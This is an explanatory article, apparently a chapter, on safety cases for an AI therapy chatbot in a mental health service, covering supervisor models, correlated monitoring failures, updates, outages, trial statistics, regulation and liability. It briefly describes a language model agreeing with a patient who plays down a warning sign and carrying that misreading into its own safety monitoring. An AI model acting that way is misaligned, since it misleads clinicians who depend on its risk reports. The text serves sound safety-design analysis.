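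The riskiest design uses one model both to treat the patient and to judge whether she is safe. If the model takes Denise's remark about her family as a sign of tiredness, it may offer her a sleep exercise, rate her risk as low, and leave the remark out of the summary for her clinician. A reviewer would see three reassuring outputs, all based on the same misreading. Running the model again with an instruction to look for danger may catch some mistakes, but the second run has the same training and blind spots.

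At the FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, raised the tendency of language models to agree with users. This tendency would then affect both therapy and safety monitoring. If Denise plays down her remark, the model could accept this in both roles.

Hippocratic AI, an American company whose voice agents telephone patients, also argues against relying on one model. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes its Polaris system, in which more than thirty supervisor models support the main one. The company reports that errors in escalating to a human fell from 7.4% with the main model alone to 0.07% with the full system. But the error rate for recognising medical speech was 7.3% with both. If the supervisors work from the same faulty transcript, one misheard word can mislead all of them.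 The system can ask the patient to clarify, and its errors in asking fell from 7.8% to 2.0%.

A service can measure how often its checks miss the same dangerous messages by running them all on one test set. If two checks each miss 20 of 200 messages and their misses are independent, both should miss about 2 of the same messages. Ten or eleven shared misses would suggest that half of each check's misses have a common cause.

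### Updates, outages and changing patients

A safety case applies to a particular version of the software. The underlying language model may belong to another company, which can change it without considering the pathway's patients. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) suggests using a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it may make. For adaptive software, the FDA would look at the limits on automatic updates and how the manufacturer will track performance and tell users about changes.

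Such a plan works only if the manufacturer controls when changes happen, so its contract with the model's supplier should fix the model version. Even then, safety tests can miss a decline in sensitivity. In a test with 300 dangerous messages, a fall from 90% to 87% would be hard to distinguish from chance, although it would mean 30% more missed emergencies. A gradual launch limits how many patients a decline affects before anyone notices it.

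A silent failure is more dangerous than an outage people know about. A system that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If emergencies occur evenly through the week, on average fewer than one patient in the tier would become acutely unwell in those hours. But if alerts stop on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, about three patients could become acutely unwell without anyone knowing. The service should send regular test alerts through the whole chain and call an engineer if a test alert doesn't arrive. It should also keep patients' telephone numbers on a separate system, since one cloud failure could otherwise disable the chatbot and the alerts and leave staff unable to contact patients.

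Unchanged software can also become less safe if the mix of patients changes, which is called population drift. If hospitals start referring patients soon after discharge and twice as many people in the tier become acutely unwell, the number of missed patients rises from 42 to about 84 a year, even though sensitivity is still 90%. The service would detect this by tracking who enters the tier and how often they deteriorate, but not by repeating the original laboratory tests.

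### What a trial with no serious events can prove

If nobody in a trial attempts suicide, the true rate may still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate p at which a trial of n patients would have no events only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n patients has an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 100 people use a chatbot in a trial and none attempts suicide, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients with no events, or about 47,000 if one patient has an event.

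The Therabot trial had 210 participants and Limbic's experiment had 227, so neither could show that the rate of rare harms is acceptably low. It is even harder to find out whether a chatbot makes such harms more common. A trial would need about 315,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

Nobody is likely to run a trial that large. Smaller trials can measure more common problems, such as reliable deterioration and alerts that clinicians answer late, but evidence about the rarest harms has to come from routine use. A tier that treats 8,000 people at a time, for 8.6 weeks on average, would treat 30,000 patients in about 32 weeks. The service can learn from these patients only if it finds out what happened to all of them, including those who stopped using the chatbot.

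### One company's 306,965 test conversations

Mukherjee and colleagues report that before Hippocratic AI's agent spoke to patients, 6,527 American clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, tested it in 306,965 interactions. They flagged anything that seemed unsafe. Nurses at the company then reviewed these concerns, and doctors decided the complex cases.

The company tested four successive versions of the agent. The share of interactions with correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.58%, and advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.89% in early versions to 0.08%. The reviewers found no advice in the final version that risked severe harm or death.

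This is a thorough way to find obvious faults, and far safer than discovering them with patients. But it doesn't justify the company's claim of "complete elimination of severe harm risk". Even if all 306,965 interactions had tested the final version, the true rate of advice that risks severe harm could be as high as 1 in 100,000. Hippocratic AI says it has made more than 10 million real patient calls, so about 100 of them could have included such advice.

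The tests also can't show how real patients behave or whether the agent improved anyone's health. A nurse playing a patient knows what is wrong and has a reason to stay on the line, while Ruth might give a vague answer and hang up. When the agent later called 1,627 real patients who had opted in to coaching before a colonoscopy, 30.8% completed full conversations. The three-stage review could also miss errors, because later reviewers saw only what the first clinician had flagged.

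The company's figures from live calls also need careful reading. It reports an escalation error rate of 0.07%, and says the share of calls the agent escalated fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The company presents this fall as a reduction in unnecessary transfers, and it may be right. But if the error rate is a share of all calls, every error was a missed escalation, and every escalation made was necessary, the agent missed about one in twelve of the patients who needed a human (0.07 out of 0.84). The real figure may be much lower. A service buying the agent should ask for its sensitivity, because missed escalations per call will always look low when few calls need escalating.

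The company reports that human clinicians gave correct advice only 81% of the time. However, there was no severe harm with either the clinicians or the latest agent. Whether the agent is safer depends on which errors matter most and whether patients would otherwise get a human clinician.

### Safe compared with what?

At the FDA meeting, Nicholas Jacobson warned against expecting perfection from AI therapists and compared them with self-driving cars, for which the benchmark is human performance. Human practitioners miss suicidal patients, so a service shouldn't reject software just because it makes some mistakes. The comparison fits England well, since most people there see the service within six weeks and would have a wellbeing practitioner without the software. But equal error rates would not make the two equally safe, because a bad update could affect all 8,000 patients on the same night,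 while a practitioner's bad habit affects only their own caseload.

A waiting list may seem a fair comparison for patients who would otherwise get no treatment. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which reviews evidence on digital health products, told the advisers that such tools help most when people have no other care. Several advisers still wanted stronger comparisons. A service partly controls its own waiting list, so it could make its chatbot look safer by letting the list grow.

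The third possible comparison is with the general chatbots people already use. According to the MHRA, recent research suggests that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. If the service withholds a supervised chatbot, Denise may use an unsupervised one instead. This is a strong argument for making a regulated product available to the public, but a weaker one for replacing a practitioner, because the service has other options and patients may trust a chatbot more when the NHS has assigned it to them.

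The fairest comparison is between this service and what its patients would have received without it. In an invented example, there are 14 serious harms per 10,000 patients in the AI tier, 10 with a practitioner, 20 with a general chatbot and 25 on a waiting list.

| What patients would otherwise get | Harms per 10,000 without the tier | Effect of the AI tier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% a practitioner, 5% a general chatbot, 5% a waiting list | 11.25 | Nearly 3 more harms |
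| 70% a practitioner, 10% a general chatbot, 20% a waiting list | 14 | No difference |
| 30% a practitioner, 20% a general chatbot, 50% a waiting list | 19.5 | 5.5 fewer harms |

How safe the same product is depends on the service using it. Even where the total risk doesn't change, patients who lose a practitioner take on more risk so that others can have some care. A safety case may not settle whether that is fair. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues) applies a separate structured argument about ethical acceptability to an AI telemedicine system, and a service could use a similar argument here.

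Trials that test whether a product works at all need a different comparison. The FDA notes that people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so researchers typically use an active control or a sham. A sham app would match the real one except for the therapy. Comparing the two could show whether the therapeutic content helps, but not whether Denise would be safer with a practitioner.

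### What regulators are asking for

The FDA asked its advisers to consider an AI therapist in stages, starting with a prescription product for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. Each later stage gave the software more autonomy.

| Proposed use | What the advisers wanted |
|---|---|
| By prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Testing that begins under clinician oversight; measures of daily functioning; the rate of missed safety events |
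| Without a prescription, for people already diagnosed | Mild cases only; evidence as strong as for supervised use; long-term safety data |
| AI diagnoses and treats depression alone | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or escalate when uncertain |
| AI diagnoses and treats several conditions alone | All of this to a higher standard, with close monitoring in real use |

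The advisers also wanted trials to exclude as few patients as possible. This conflicts with protecting participants, because the people developers most want to exclude, such as those with suicidal thoughts, are the ones whose safety is most in doubt. Starting under close supervision is a sensible way to include them. The advisers thought children would need much stronger evidence and continuous clinician oversight. They set no numerical thresholds for any of this.

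TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), the FDA pilot that includes Limbic's Unpacked, lets companies gather real-world data before authorisation instead of after it. SonderMind, another of the four participants, plans an app for use alongside therapy or medication, and its exclusions include suicidality, manic episodes and psychosis, according to MedTech Dive. The pilot could provide the large numbers of patients that trials lack, but it would still need a comparison group.

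Both companies can be paid through ACCESS, the linked Medicare model that pays for improvement. ACCESS gives them little financial reason to prevent rare disasters. If half of 10,000 patients improve, one additional suicide hardly changes a company's income. Regulators therefore need to judge safety separately from the results that earn payment.

In November 2026, the MHRA and NICE launched a British testing programme called the AI in Mental Health Airlock, which will build on the recommendations of the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. NICE can use it to try out methods without affecting its live evaluations, so a company shouldn't present a place in the Airlock as official approval. The MHRA also points out that device regulations may cover only some mental health chatbots, depending on whether they have a medical purpose, and software that treats Denise's depression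 clearly has one.

### Monitoring, suspension and liability

Safety checks need to continue after approval. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the United States during a ten-year period later had serious recalls. The recalled devices had no consistent features that would have identified them beforehand.

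A service needs to decide in advance how many incidents in a month will make it act. Suppose it normally learns of 3.5 missed emergencies a month and sets the limit at 8. If the rate hasn't changed, 8 or more will still occur by chance in about one month in 37. If the true rate has doubled, there is a 40% chance of reaching 8 in any month, so the service would take two or three months on average to notice. A lower limit would find the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. Single events still need their own investigation, because a month with only 3 missed emergencies might include a death that exposed a serious fault.

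Conditions for suspending part or all of Denise's service might look like this:

| Condition | Immediate action |
|---|---|
| The model changes without a completed safety test | Restore the previous version, or stop AI treatment |
| No clinician is on duty | Stop AI treatment and direct patients to a staffed crisis line |
| More than 5% of emergency alerts in a week miss the 15-minute limit | Stop admissions and add staff |
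| Missed emergencies reach the monthly limit | Stop admissions, investigate, and increase human checks |
| A fault could affect danger detection for everyone | Suspend the chatbot and contact patients, starting with those who have recent alerts |

Suspending the software is also dangerous, since patients may lose their main source of support overnight. Calling all 8,000 patients for five minutes each would take 667 hours. A service without enough staff to do this will be tempted to keep faulty software running, so the safety case needs to include a realistic plan for switching it off.

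If Denise is harmed, the courts may have to divide responsibility between the trust, its clinicians and the software company. The trust would probably owe her a duty of care whether it assigned her a practitioner or a chatbot. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 can make producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is unsettled whether software alone counts as a product. A newer European Union directive explicitly includes software but doesn't apply in England.

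Speakers at the FDA meeting saw similar gaps in the United States. Andrew Trister of Verily said that technology companies lack the malpractice arrangements that cover clinicians. He suggested using actuarial models to estimate the risk, and agreements to indemnify those who deploy the tools. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, worried that companies could use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against claims from people their products had harmed.

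The hazard log could become evidence in such a case. If it records that managers accepted a gap in night cover, Denise's lawyers could use that entry against them. That may tempt a service to keep its log vague, but failing to identify an obvious hazard could look just as bad. Whoever signs to accept a remaining risk should also have the budget to reduce it.
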